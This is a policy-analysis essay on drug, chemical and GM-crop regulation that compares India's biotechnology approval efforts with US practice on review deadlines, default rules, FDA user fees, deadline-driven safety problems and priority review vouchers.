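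The Biotechnology Regulatory Authority of India Bill reached the lower house of parliament on 22 April 2013. According to PRS India's *The Biotechnology Regulatory Authority of India Bill 2013*, the proposed authority would have regulated research, imports, manufacture and release into the environment. It would have taken over the power over new crops from the environment ministry's committee. A tribunal with one judge and five technical members would have heard appeals. The bill did not specify who would pay if an approved product caused damage.

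PRS India's copy of the bill, *The Biotechnology Regulatory Authority of India Bill, 2013* (2013), contains a clause giving it priority over other laws, but another clause leaves the laws on drugs and food standards outside its scope. Even with this single window, a company with a new medicine could still have faced a second regulator.

Opposition parties protested, and India Environment Portal's *The Biotechnology Regulatory Authority of India Bill, 2013* (2013) traces the controversy to the bill's "easy single window approval mechanism" for genetically modified (GM) crops. The bill was meant to remove vetoes, but its opponents could still block it in parliament, and it lapsed in 2014 when that parliament ended. Koul (2014) reports in *BRAI Bill* that Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, who ran the drug company Biocon, blamed politicians for a lack of will. The politicians may instead have judged that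 voters distrusted the plan.

### Crops that go around the approval system

Some farmers planted the crops without waiting for approval. Around 2019, farmers in Maharashtra and Gujarat openly grew unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton to protest against the committee's inaction, and a farmer in Haryana was found growing Bt brinjal, according to AgroPages. By the 2025–26 season, unapproved types of cotton covered an estimated 2.6 to 2.9 million hectares, roughly a quarter of India's cotton land. Herbicide-tolerant cotton appeals to farmers because spraying costs 750 to 850 rupees an acre, while weeding by hand costs 12,000 to 15,000, according to Financial Express' *Up to 30% of India's cotton area under 'illegal' GM hybrids*.

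The estimate may be too high. Two seed industry associations, whose members lose sales to illegal seed, commissioned the study, and the researchers took their 227 samples from districts they had picked as likely hotspots. Even half that area would be a serious failure of control. Illegal seed also spreads without the conditions that approval would have attached, such as planting strips of ordinary cotton to slow resistance in bollworms. A long review protects the environment only if the product stays off the market in the meantime.

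The Indian Express editorial *Unregulated use of GM* blames only the government, for blocking approvals. A column in the same newspaper, *In cotton fields, policy is undoing what science built*, gives a different explanation. The central government cut the fee that seed firms paid for Monsanto's technology by 74 per cent in 2015 and abolished it by 2020, and Monsanto withdrew its application for a herbicide-tolerant cotton. If the fee cuts drove Monsanto away, a single approving office would not have brought it back.

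An expert committee in India's environment ministry approved the release of a GM mustard hybrid, DMH-11, in October 2022, but the approval has become stuck in court. In July 2024 two Supreme Court judges disagreed about whether it was lawful. Justice B. V. Nagarathna objected that nobody from the Indian Council of Medical Research had attended the decisive meeting, so the committee had not considered the effects on health, as The New Indian Express' *Supreme Court issues split verdict on GM mustard approval* reports. Justice Sanjay Karol thought the committee had done its job. The judges agreed only that courts could review the approval and that the government should draft a national policy on GM crops. If Nagarathna is right, a single office that takes over the powers of others must also bring in their expertise, or legal challenges may take up the time it saved.

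A three-judge bench took up the case in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *SC bench to hear pleas against commercial cultivation of GM mustard*, but the case was still unresolved in October 2026. A panel of ministers had begun its own review of GM food crops that February, according to the research firm BMI's *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026). Bt cotton remained the only GM crop that Indian farmers could legally grow.

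Gene-edited rice has moved much faster because the government exempted it from most of the process. In March 2022 the environment ministry exempted certain edited plants from the rules for GM crops, as Financial Express' *Fast-track approvals of new seed varieties* explains. The exemption covers small changes to a plant's own genes that leave no foreign DNA behind. India announced two such varieties in May 2025. According to Bansal's *Gene-edited rice*, growers were due to multiply seed of one, Pusa DST Rice 1, in the winter of 2026 for farmers to sow in 2027.

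Exempting a whole category of products saves more time than any single approval window, but the government has to draw the line in the right place. Down To Earth's *More than weeds* points out that herbicide-tolerant rice, which breeders produced by mutation and without foreign genes, largely avoided the scrutiny that held back GM mustard. Both crops encourage farmers to spray herbicide, so regulators who are concerned about spraying should review both. A farm union alliance objects to gene-edited rice because of patents and the threat to local varieties (Hindustan Times, *SKM opposes release of gene-edited rice varieties*). An activist has also accused officials of contempt of court for releasing gene-edited rice before the national policy was ready. The court had not yet heard that petition in October 2026, according to Amar Ujala's *जीएम फसलों से पारंपरिक किस्मों को नुकसान* (2026).

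### Regulators that also promote

The number of offices matters less if the office that decides on approval must also promote the product. The United States has twice split an agency to separate these two jobs.

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage civilian nuclear power while also licensing reactors. Critics said that promoting the industry weakened the commission's oversight of it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and the following January a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety while another agency took over development, though many of the same staff stayed on. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. Later critics made the opposite complaint, that a body responsible only for safety had little reason to care about power stations that were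 never built. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission so that regulation would not needlessly limit nuclear energy. The 1974 split probably clarified who was responsible for safety, but its effect on safety or delay is hard to measure, since reactor orders nearly stopped soon afterwards, when construction costs were rising rapidly and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

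The Minerals Management Service leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated the companies' safety. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department divided these jobs among three bodies in 2010 and 2011. Safety inspectors no longer answered to an agency head who also had to raise revenue. But Carrigan's finding that legislators had wanted a pro-industry policy suggests that the split could achieve only so much, since the same legislators controlled the new safety office's budget. The split also meant that an oil company needed one office to approve its exploration plan and another to permit its well. A single window is supposed to spare companies these separate approvals.

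A government can separate promotion from regulation and still have only one approving office, as long as the promoter has no vote. India's 2013 biotechnology bill met this condition only partly. It proposed an independent authority, but the bill came from the science ministry, whose Department of Biotechnology promotes the industry. According to ISAAA's *Biotechnology Regulatory Authority of India Bill Introduced in Parliament* (2013), a board drawn from several ministries would have overseen the authority. That might have kept one ministry from dominating, though promoters could have sat on the board too.

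The Indian Council of Agricultural Research now has a similar conflict. In July 2026 it helped organise a meeting with the seed industry's federation that called for "time-bound approval processes", as Asianet Newsable's *Experts urge regulatory reforms for safe adoption of GM, GE crops* reports. The council provided a useful outside check when it tested Mahyco's cotton in 2001, but its own institutes bred both of the gene-edited rice varieties, so someone else would have to test those independently.

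## Deadlines and what happens when they pass

Applicants want to know when a decision will come, however many offices share the approval. A government can promise an answer by a certain date, but the promise means little without a default rule for what happens if the date is missed. That rule determines who bears the consequences when an office falls behind.

### Default rules in use

The FDA faces almost no penalty for missing its review goals for drugs. The agency aims to meet its ten-month and six-month goals for nine in ten applications, but no law requires it to meet the dates, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a goal date passes, the drug stays off the market while the review continues. However, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the FDA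 risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed the goals.

A company that wants to start testing a drug on people sends the FDA its plan and may begin 30 days later unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". (The American review of AI models that began in 2026 also has a 30-day window.) Permission by default is easier to defend for a trial than for a drug on sale, because a first trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers who have consented, a separate ethics board must approve it, and the FDA can still stop it later.

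Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and then usually wait 30 days. If either agency asks for more documents, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. The companies may then merge unless a court stops them. Silence from the agencies doesn't amount to approval, because the government can still sue to undo the merger afterwards.

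The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 goes furthest in the applicant's favour. It covers permits for many service businesses, though not for health care, transport or banking. Each authority must set a reasonable period for its decision and announce it in advance. The period starts when the application is complete, and the authority can extend it once for a complex case. If the authority hasn't replied by the deadline, the permit counts as granted. A country can choose a different default where it has an overriding public interest to protect. Silence can mean refusal, as it generally did in French administrative law until 2014, where it gave the applicant a decision to challenge in court.

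Default rules also affect how people behave before the deadline. If silence means approval, an applicant gains by sending more documents than the office can read, a tactic Wagner called information capture. If a request for data extends the wait, an overworked official can delay the decision by asking for data nobody needs. If a missed target has no consequence for the product, applicants will press for penalties on the agency.

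### Silence in American chemical and drug law

The United States has twice abandoned a rule that let a product onto the market if regulators did not act by a deadline. The more recent case concerns industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the wait to 180 days, and it could restrict the chemical if it had grounds to. If it did nothing, the manufacturer could start. The law did not require the company to test the chemical before giving notice, so the EPA often had little evidence to act on.

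Congress reversed the default in 2016. The EPA must now make a finding on the risk of every new chemical before the company may begin manufacture. The 90-day limit remains in the law. If the EPA misses it, the agency must refund the company's fee as a penalty, but the company still has to wait for the finding. Many reviews have since run past the limit, and chemical companies complain of a backlog. The delays are easy to count, but it is hard to tell how much the change has improved safety because the harmful chemicals that the old rule let through are hard to count.

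From 1938 to 1962, a new drug application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's medical reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate and declared the application incomplete, and the 60 days began again each time the company resubmitted it. She was still asking questions in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress then required every new drug to have the FDA's explicit approval. Kelsey had blocked thalidomide by using the old system's one loophole, but a less stubborn or busier reviewer might have let the 60 days run out.

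### The price of a shorter review

A simple example separates the effect of a shorter deadline from that of the default rule. Suppose companies submit 100 products, 10 of which are dangerous. A 12-week review catches nine of the dangerous products, and a 4-week review catches six. Neither review rejects a safe product.

1. The short review lets four dangerous products through and the long review lets one through, a difference of three.
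2. The short review brings 90 safe products to market eight weeks sooner, a gain of 720 product-weeks.
3. Dividing 720 by three gives 240 product-weeks gained for each extra dangerous product.

Whether the short review does more good than harm depends on how much harm a dangerous product does and how soon someone notices. If the product stays on sale for a year, the short review is worthwhile when the product's weekly harm is less than about 4.6 times a safe product's weekly benefit (240 divided by 52). If the authorities can remove it after 12 weeks, the threshold rises to 20 times. An office that monitors products closely after approval can therefore justify a quicker review.

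Now suppose that the office has four weeks but leaves a fifth of the files unread, and that silence means approval. The 20 unread files contain two dangerous products on average, and both go on sale. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of the other eight and miss 3.2, so 5.2 dangerous products pass. If silence instead meant a four-week extension, and the office used it to read the remaining files, only four dangerous products would pass. The 18 safe products in those 20 files would go on sale four weeks later, a total delay of 72 product-weeks.

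| Arrangement | Dangerous products that pass | Product-weeks gained over the 12-week review |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks, every file read | 1 | 0 |
| 4 weeks, every file read | 4 | 720 |
| 4 weeks, a fifth unread, silence means approval | 5.2 | 720 |
| 4 weeks, a fifth unread, silence means 4 more weeks | 4 | 648 |

Compared with the extra wait, approval by silence gains 72 product-weeks and lets through 1.2 more dangerous products. That is 60 product-weeks for each additional dangerous product, a quarter of what shortening the review gains. The result would be worse if the unread files were the difficult ones. If they contained four of the ten dangerous products, 6.4 of the ten would pass.

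The calculation assumes that the office eventually reads the leftover files. If it never does, 18 safe products are never approved, and approval by silence looks more reasonable. A government that requires explicit approval therefore has to pay for enough reviewers to decide every application.

### Fees in return for speed

The United States chose to fund drug reviewers with the industry's money. By the late 1980s the FDA had a backlog of applications and too few people to read them. Carpenter and colleagues note that since the 1970s critics had complained less about the drugs the FDA rejected than about how long it took to approve others. AIDS made the complaint urgent, because patients had few treatments and often little time. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP held a large protest at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand quicker access. Drug companies also pressed for faster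 review.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire reviewers and clear its backlog. In return, the FDA accepted review goals of 12 months for a standard application and six for a priority one. It could collect the fees only if Congress kept up its own spending, so that the money would add reviewers instead of replacing public funds. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, it cut the standard goal to ten months (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008).

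The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. But the goals were introduced together with the money, so they can't explain the whole drop. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and having more reviewers would probably have made reviews faster even without the goals.

Opponents argued from the start that fees would make the FDA depend on the companies it regulated. The stronger argument for this is that the agency relies on fees to pay salaries and needs a new agreement with the industry every five years. The fees give the FDA little financial reason to approve any particular drug, because a company pays its application fee whether the drug is approved or refused. An extra approval also doesn't raise the agency's total income from annual fees, since the FDA sets a revenue target first and then divides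 it among the products.

### The negotiations for 2027

Before Congress renews the law that allows the fees, the FDA negotiates a "commitment letter" that lists its goals. The FDA says the goals for 2023 to 2027 came out of discussions with drug companies, patient and consumer advocates, health professionals and others. The next renewal is due by the end of September 2027.

For the current round, the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, an online log of the talks, lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and 8 January 2026, and three with everyone else over almost the same period. Industry met the agency in separate groups on finance, manufacturing, review before approval, safety after approval and non-prescription drugs, under a steering committee. Topics at the three general meetings included pilot schemes for drug development, patients' experience, safety after approval and exemptions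 for rare-disease drugs, but the log does not list manufacturing or non-prescription drugs among them.

In April 2026 the FDA gave consumer groups an overview of the proposed agreement. The groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to the FDA's minutes (2026). A month later the FDA told patient and consumer groups that the negotiations with industry had ended. The groups could still send written comments, but only on a finished text, much as outsiders do when an agency publishes a proposed rule.

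The agency released the letter on 14 August 2026. Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) reports that the negotiations took more than a year. Comments closed on 16 October, and the final version is due in Congress by 15 January 2027. The review timelines do not change, according to *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary by BIO, the biotechnology industry's main trade group.

The changes to the fees suggest that industry did not simply dictate the terms. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes them. An applicant would pay half the usual fee if its file included at least one early trial anchored in the United States and begun after 1 October 2027. Only companies based in the United States could claim the small-business waiver. A company whose drug had been exempt from the application fee because it treated a rare disease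 would pay half a fee when it first sought approval for a common disease. The FDA's log records fee incentives for domestic development as the agency's own proposal. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the talks are good evidence of privileged access, but establishing capture would also require showing that the resulting goals harm the public.

Researchers on lobbying have wanted a record of early contacts, and the log partly provides one. Readers can see when industry met the FDA, what they discussed, and that industry made a counterproposal in some sessions. No comparable record existed for the Indian White Paper.

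An agency with money and goals can still miss deadlines if staff leave. The FDA lost many employees in 2025 and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026). Estimates of the effect on deadlines differ. The bank RBC put the agency's on-time rate at around 75 per cent in the second half of 2025, according to BioSpace's *6 FDA Decisions To Watch in Q1 2026* (2026). But Silverman and Pham's *It's About Time* (2026) found that the FDA met nearly all its goals for novel products in 2025.

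The two figures may cover different products and periods, and they may treat postponements differently. The FDA can move a goal date when a company sends substantial new information. It did this for a gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, moving the date from 9 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. If the FDA decides by the later date, it can count the goal as met, even though investors who expected the earlier date see a delay.

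### Approvals just before the deadline

If reviewers hurry to meet a deadline, approvals should bunch just before it, and the hurried ones should turn out worse. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in their 2008 paper *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, using approval times for new drugs from 1950 to 2004. According to the medical newsletter item *News Briefs*, drugs that the FDA approved shortly before the deadline had up to five times the rate of later withdrawals or serious safety warnings. The item lists the painkiller Vioxx and the diabetes drug Rezulin among them.

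The *New England Journal of Medicine* later printed a correction to the paper. In a reply in the journal, three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, disputed whether the result was robust. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect.

Carpenter returned to the question in 2012 with new co-authors and a longer period, covering 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. The study gives persuasive evidence that deadlines affected when drugs were approved. Under the six-month goal, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. For standard drugs, the likelihood of approval peaked in the twelfth month while the goal was 12 months, and in the tenth after Congress cut the goal to ten. Before 1992 there was no such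 pattern. There is no obvious medical reason for drugs to become ready for approval two months earlier just as the goal changed.

The evidence on safety is less precise. Carpenter and colleagues used 337 approvals from 1993 to 2007 to compare drugs cleared in the two months before a deadline with drugs cleared at other times. They adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the year. The deadline drugs had 6.9 times the odds of a later withdrawal on safety grounds and 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American label. But few drugs are ever withdrawn, and the standard errors imply plausible ranges of about 1.5 to more than 30 for withdrawals and about 1.2 to nearly 9 for boxed warnings.

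The drugs approved at the deadline may have been riskier to begin with, since hard cases take longer. That would explain why they did worse than drugs cleared early, but it explains less well why they did worse than a comparison group that also included drugs cleared after the deadline, which had taken even longer. However, a late approval often follows a request for more evidence, so those later drugs may have been safer because the company had answered the FDA's doubts.

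Rushed work at the end of the review is a plausible explanation. The FDA settles the label's doses and warnings at that stage, and a careless label can make a good drug harmful. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried about a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an outside advisory committee.

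The FDA counts a decision made one day late as a miss, just like one made six months late. This adds to the pressure on reviewers to finish before the deadline, but leaves them much less reason to hurry once it has passed. The agency could also meet its goal by refusing a drug, which sends the work back to the company. But a refusal immediately angers the applicant and perhaps its patients, while harm from a hasty approval may take years to appear.

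The FDA's own researchers reached a different result. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) covers 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. Neither the size of the trials nor the timing of the review predicted later boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. Priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely to receive a new boxed warning, though the team told Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, that doctors accept more risk when treating serious conditions.

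The sample contained only 11 withdrawals and 30 boxed warnings, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of deadlines. The FDA also had a stake in the answer, although its staff had better access to the data than anyone else.

Another study from the same year, by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, supports Carpenter. It followed 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that products approved close to the deadline had significantly more safety problems. Downing's team counted 123 events, but 59 of these were safety communications, a milder action that the FDA's researchers had left out. Including them makes an effect easier to detect, but it also means counting less serious harm.

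The bunching of approvals is well established, and the evidence on balance suggests some loss of safety, though the size of that loss is still uncertain.

### The December rush

Reviewers also hurry to meet dates that no law has set. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6 per cent of approvals, compared with about 8 per cent if they were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

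Formal review goals can't explain the rise in approvals in December. They run from the date of each application, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think officials are finishing pending work before a break. Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported side effects than comparable drugs, although the American figure was only marginally significant after the researchers adjusted for disease and year. The excess was larger in years when a higher share of approvals came in December.

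They tested several other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others. The result also held after they adjusted for the size of each drug's market, which matters because popular drugs collect more side-effect reports. Companies did not seem to be timing weak applications for a December decision, since drugs whose ten-month or six-month goal fell in December did not have more reported side effects than others.

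To estimate the number of additional deaths, Cohen and colleagues started with 77 December approvals a year in America and Europe, and about 1,200 reported side effects for an ordinary drug. A 20 per cent increase adds roughly 18,500 reports. About 7.6 per cent of American reports involve a death, so the additional reports correspond to some 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raised the estimate to as many as 9,000.

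These numbers are rough. A report records only a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and the patient may have died of the disease. But doctors also fail to report many side effects. Cohen and colleagues stress that they could not count the patients whom earlier approval helped. If regulators are normally too cautious, rushing approvals in December may bring their standard closer to the right one, though it would be odd to limit that benefit to drugs under review that month.

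### The health gains from faster review

Studies of the whole user-fee law have found large benefits. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used data on drug sales and on how long the FDA took to review and withdraw drugs to estimate the value of earlier access. They estimated that the law was worth $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers and another $7 billion to $11 billion to producers, and that quicker access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

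They compared this gain with a loss of at most 56,000 life-years from unsafe drugs. They called that figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed to the law every later withdrawal of a drug submitted in the law's first ten years, and had assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Even their lowest estimate of the gain was two and a half times this upper bound. A related summary by Philipson and Sun put the benefit of faster review at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $16.6 billion.

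The method favours the law in two ways. Sales are an imperfect guide to health, since doctors may prescribe a heavily advertised new drug that works no better than an old one. The upper bound on harm also covers only drugs that left the market. It excludes patients harmed by a drug that stayed on sale with the wrong dose or a missing warning, the kind of harm a hurried label would cause.

Research summarised by PNHP, an American doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, is less favourable to the 1992 law. Of the drugs released after the law, 26.7 per cent were later withdrawn or received a boxed warning, compared with 21.2 per cent of earlier ones. Faster review may have caused some of the increase, but the FDA may also have become better at finding problems or quicker to issue warnings. Comparing the two periods cannot separate these causes.

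### Whether the results conflict

The studies of deadlines and health gains are compatible because they make different comparisons. Philipson and colleagues compared the user-fee system with the slower one it replaced, while Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs within the new system according to when the FDA cleared them. A law can save many lives by cutting a year from the average review and still cause some deaths by rushing decisions in the final weeks. If so, the best response is to keep reviews fast but make the final weeks less rushed. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may have done more good than harm.

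There is more disagreement about the size of the harm. If each death in Cohen and colleagues' lowest estimate took away ten years of life, the annual loss would be 14,000 life-years. Four years of such losses would equal Philipson and colleagues' upper bound on the harm from the user-fee law. The two estimates cover different harms, since Cohen and colleagues included Europe and counted side effects from drugs that stayed on sale. The December rush also can't be blamed on the law, because it occurs in countries that the law does not cover. Still, the comparison suggests that counting only withdrawn drugs captures a small part of the harm a careless approval can do.

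Neither approach can identify the ideal length of a review, because that would require knowing how many more dangerous drugs each additional month catches, which the worked example assumed. The gains from speed were probably largest when the FDA was taking nearly three years and files may have spent much of that time waiting for a reviewer. Ending that wait adds little safety risk, but cutting a review from ten months to six could add more if reviewers are already working throughout. The benefits of the 1992 law are therefore weak evidence for a much shorter deadline now.

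### Making deadlines less abrupt

An agency can keep a deadline and still weaken the incentive to rush, for example by allowing an extension for a stated reason. The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would let the FDA extend a goal date once, by three months, when an inspection finds problems at a factory and the company is trying to correct them. This reform is sensible but narrow, because it would not give more time to a reviewer who is worried about the trial data two weeks before the deadline.

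Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for seasonal bunching. Regulators could cap a month's approvals at twice the monthly average over the previous 11 months, or take a second look in January at the drugs they cleared in the December rush. The cap would spread the work, but it could also hold back a good drug only because other drugs had already filled that month's limit. A second look would make patients wait a few more weeks, but it would focus effort on the decisions most likely to contain mistakes.

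The FDA could also publish the average length of its overruns alongside the share of decisions made on time. Finishing a late review would then still earn some credit, and a reviewer would lose less by taking another two weeks. The agency could add the later safety record of drugs cleared near the deadline to the same table. The proposed agreement includes an outside assessment of the review process, which Arnold & Porter describes as a study of refusals, missed goals, extensions and communication with companies. Unless the assessment also compares the drugs' later safety, Congress could learn from it that decisions had become more punctual but not whether they had become worse.

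## Who gets the faster review

Unlike a deadline that applies to every drug, a priority lane changes the order of the queue, which gives each company a reason to lobby for its own place. Suppose an office that finishes one application a month has ten waiting and moves the tenth to the front. That drug gains nine months and the other nine lose a month each, so the total wait stays the same. Patients benefit only if the favoured drug is worth more to them than the drugs it overtook, but its maker benefits either way. In 1992 the FDA estimated that companies earned an average of $10 million for each extra month a drug was on sale, according to a newspaper report that Carpenter and Ting cite in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). At that rate the tenth company gains $90 million and each of the others loses $10 million, so it has far more reason to lobby than any of them.

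### Favouritism without capture

In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) modelled a regulator that treats all companies alike and found that large, established ones would still tend to get quicker approvals. He therefore warned against assuming that whoever goes first must have lobbied for it.

In the model, the office watches trials in which a drug harms some patients and not others. The harm observed by time t is X(t) = µt + σz(t), where µ is the drug's true danger and σz(t) is chance. The office starts by expecting a danger of m, with variance s. Once it has seen harm x by time t, it has an estimate of the danger and some remaining uncertainty, S(t):

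- estimate = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)
- S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

The estimate is a weighted average of the first guess and the trial results, and the results count for more as time passes.

Approval is hard to reverse because a recall does not repair the office's reputation once the public has seen the mistake. The office therefore keeps studying a drug even after the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. It approves only when the estimated danger falls below a threshold, simplified here as δA − W(t), where A is the political payoff from approval, δ is a discount rate, and W(t) is the value of waiting for more data. The threshold rises as the office learns, because further data become less valuable. It also rises with political pressure, which increases A.

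A familiar company has an advantage because the office is less uncertain about its next product. Suppose δA is 8 on some scale of danger. If waiting is worth 3 for a newcomer's drug, the office approves it only if its estimated danger is below 5. If waiting is worth only 1 for a familiar company's drug, an estimate below 7 is enough. When both estimates are 6, the office approves the familiar company's drug and keeps studying the newcomer's. A somewhat poor safety record need not cancel this advantage. If the record raises the familiar company's estimate to 6.5, the office still approves its drug first, but at 7.5 it does not.

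The first drug for a disease also has an advantage, because it meets the most unmet demand. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures half of them. A second drug that cures 60 per cent would help only 300 of the remaining 500, so the office has less to gain from approving it quickly, even though it is the better drug. If the first drug had cured only 10 per cent and the second cured 90, the second would normally go faster. Large companies benefit because they can often afford to enter new markets first and can survive a delay that would ruin a start-up.

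Organised patients raise the payoff further. Carpenter weights each disease by the number of citizens per patient who will pressure the office or the politicians who oversee it, and he assumes that patients stop once they have a treatment. The AIDS activists who protested at the FDA fit this assumption fairly well. When the price of an existing drug, AZT, angered them, they chained themselves inside the New York Stock Exchange instead. AZT's maker then cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400.

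### Evidence that would separate learning from capture

Mary Olson found that the FDA gave faster approvals between 1990 and 1992 to companies with more employees, more research and more applications. Findings like this are often used as evidence of capture, but an office that had learned to trust these companies would also favour them.

Carpenter proposes several ways to tell familiarity from capture. If familiarity is the cause, a company's size should matter much less among companies with the same number of past applications. A company's safety record should also affect how fast its drugs get approved, which capture theory does not predict. And the first drug for a disease should have the biggest head start where patients are well organised, whereas a captured office would respond to how well the manufacturers are organised.

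Comparing companies by past applications is the weakest of these tests, because a company that applies often also has more chances to befriend officials. The test based on patients is better, but some patient groups have ties to drug companies, so a researcher would need to know who funds them. Both explanations can also be true. In Carpenter's model, a company with political influence gains even more from being first.

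### Choosing when to apply

Carpenter's model takes the flow of applications as given, but companies decide when to apply. Carpenter and Ting therefore let a company choose, after each test, whether to apply, test again or give up. The company knows more about its product than the regulator does, and the regulator has a higher standard for approval. A company with a weak product can apply early and hope the regulator mistakes it for a strong one, or it can pay for another test.

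After short testing, wrongful approvals should be more common among large companies. A large company with a weak product can afford another test, so the regulator needs fewer refusals to deter it from applying too soon. The regulator therefore accepts more early applications from large companies, including some bad ones. After long testing, wrongful approvals should be more common among small companies. A small company that has kept paying for tests appears confident in its product, so the regulator accepts more of its applications, including more bad ones. Wrongful refusals should be more common among small companies after short testing and among large companies after long testing.

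Carpenter and Ting tested the predictions about wrongful approvals on two sets of FDA decisions. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they measured wrongful approvals by the length of the serious label changes that government auditors later recorded. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they checked whether any highly developed country had withdrawn the product. In both sets, more experience was associated with fewer later problems among larger companies with long development times. The estimated effect was large enough to eliminate nearly all withdrawals, so its direction is more believable than its size. The prediction for short development times had little support, with a statistically significant result in only one group of 18 drugs.

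The model also suggests a danger in fast lanes. A cheaper application is weaker evidence that the company believes in its product, so the regulator should refuse more often. That reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. But refusing a drug is harder after the regulator's own leaders have publicly called it a national priority.

### Priority review and tradable vouchers

The FDA ordinarily grants priority review based on medical need. In 2007 Congress added a way to buy it. A company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease receives a voucher, which it can use or sell, for priority review of another drug. Congress later extended the vouchers to other groups of drugs, including those for rare childhood diseases. Companies have paid about $67 million to $350 million for a voucher, although it shortens the FDA's review goal by only four months.

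The vouchers reward research that the market neglects. Because companies can sell them, officials don't choose who gets the faster review, and it goes to whichever company pays the most. That company's drug may be of little medical importance, but FDA staff still have to review it ahead of others in the queue.

### The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promised a decision in one to two months, compared with at least six in other priority programmes. *FDA Commissioner Launches Pilot Program To Speed Review of Certain Drugs* (Florence and Turow, 2025) lists four priorities from the launch: a health crisis, more innovative cures, unmet public health needs and domestic manufacturing. By October the list also included affordability. The new voucher exists alongside the tradable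 ones, but a company cannot sell it, according to the online tracker *CNPV Dashboard*.

The FDA said at the launch that the commissioner would choose the recipients. BioCentury's *Makary’s priority pathway charts new territory, linking regulatory decisions to national security* called this a break with precedent because a political appointee would select the participants using criteria not directly related to patient benefit. Drug executives welcomed the plan in public, but some industry leaders, patient advocates and FDA officials worried in private.

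The FDA named nine recipients of its National Priority Vouchers on 16 October 2025, although it had said there would be only five in the first year (Tobolowsky and Butler, *Inaugural Class of Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Recipients Announced*, 2025). It named six more in November. The total had reached 22 drugs when the consumer group CSPI (2026) examined the programme.

Some awards looked like part of a bargain. In the FDA's announcement of the second batch, Makary said vouchers went to products where the company "has agreed" to lower prices, manufacture domestically or meet another priority. He had earlier said the maker of a hearing-loss treatment might charge very little or nothing for it, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA names 9 first recipients of 1- to 2-month priority review vouchers*. CSPI found that companies with White House drug-pricing deals marketed ten of the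 22 chosen drugs.

That figure is a good reason to ask questions but weak evidence of favouritism, because large companies develop many promising drugs and the White House had sought pricing deals from them in particular. The bargain also resembles McChesney's rent extraction more than capture by industry, because officials were using their control over timing to obtain concessions. Cheaper drugs may well serve the public, but a low price does not make a drug quicker to check, and a company that expects a concession to bring a faster review has reason to offer one even if the evidence for its drug is weak.

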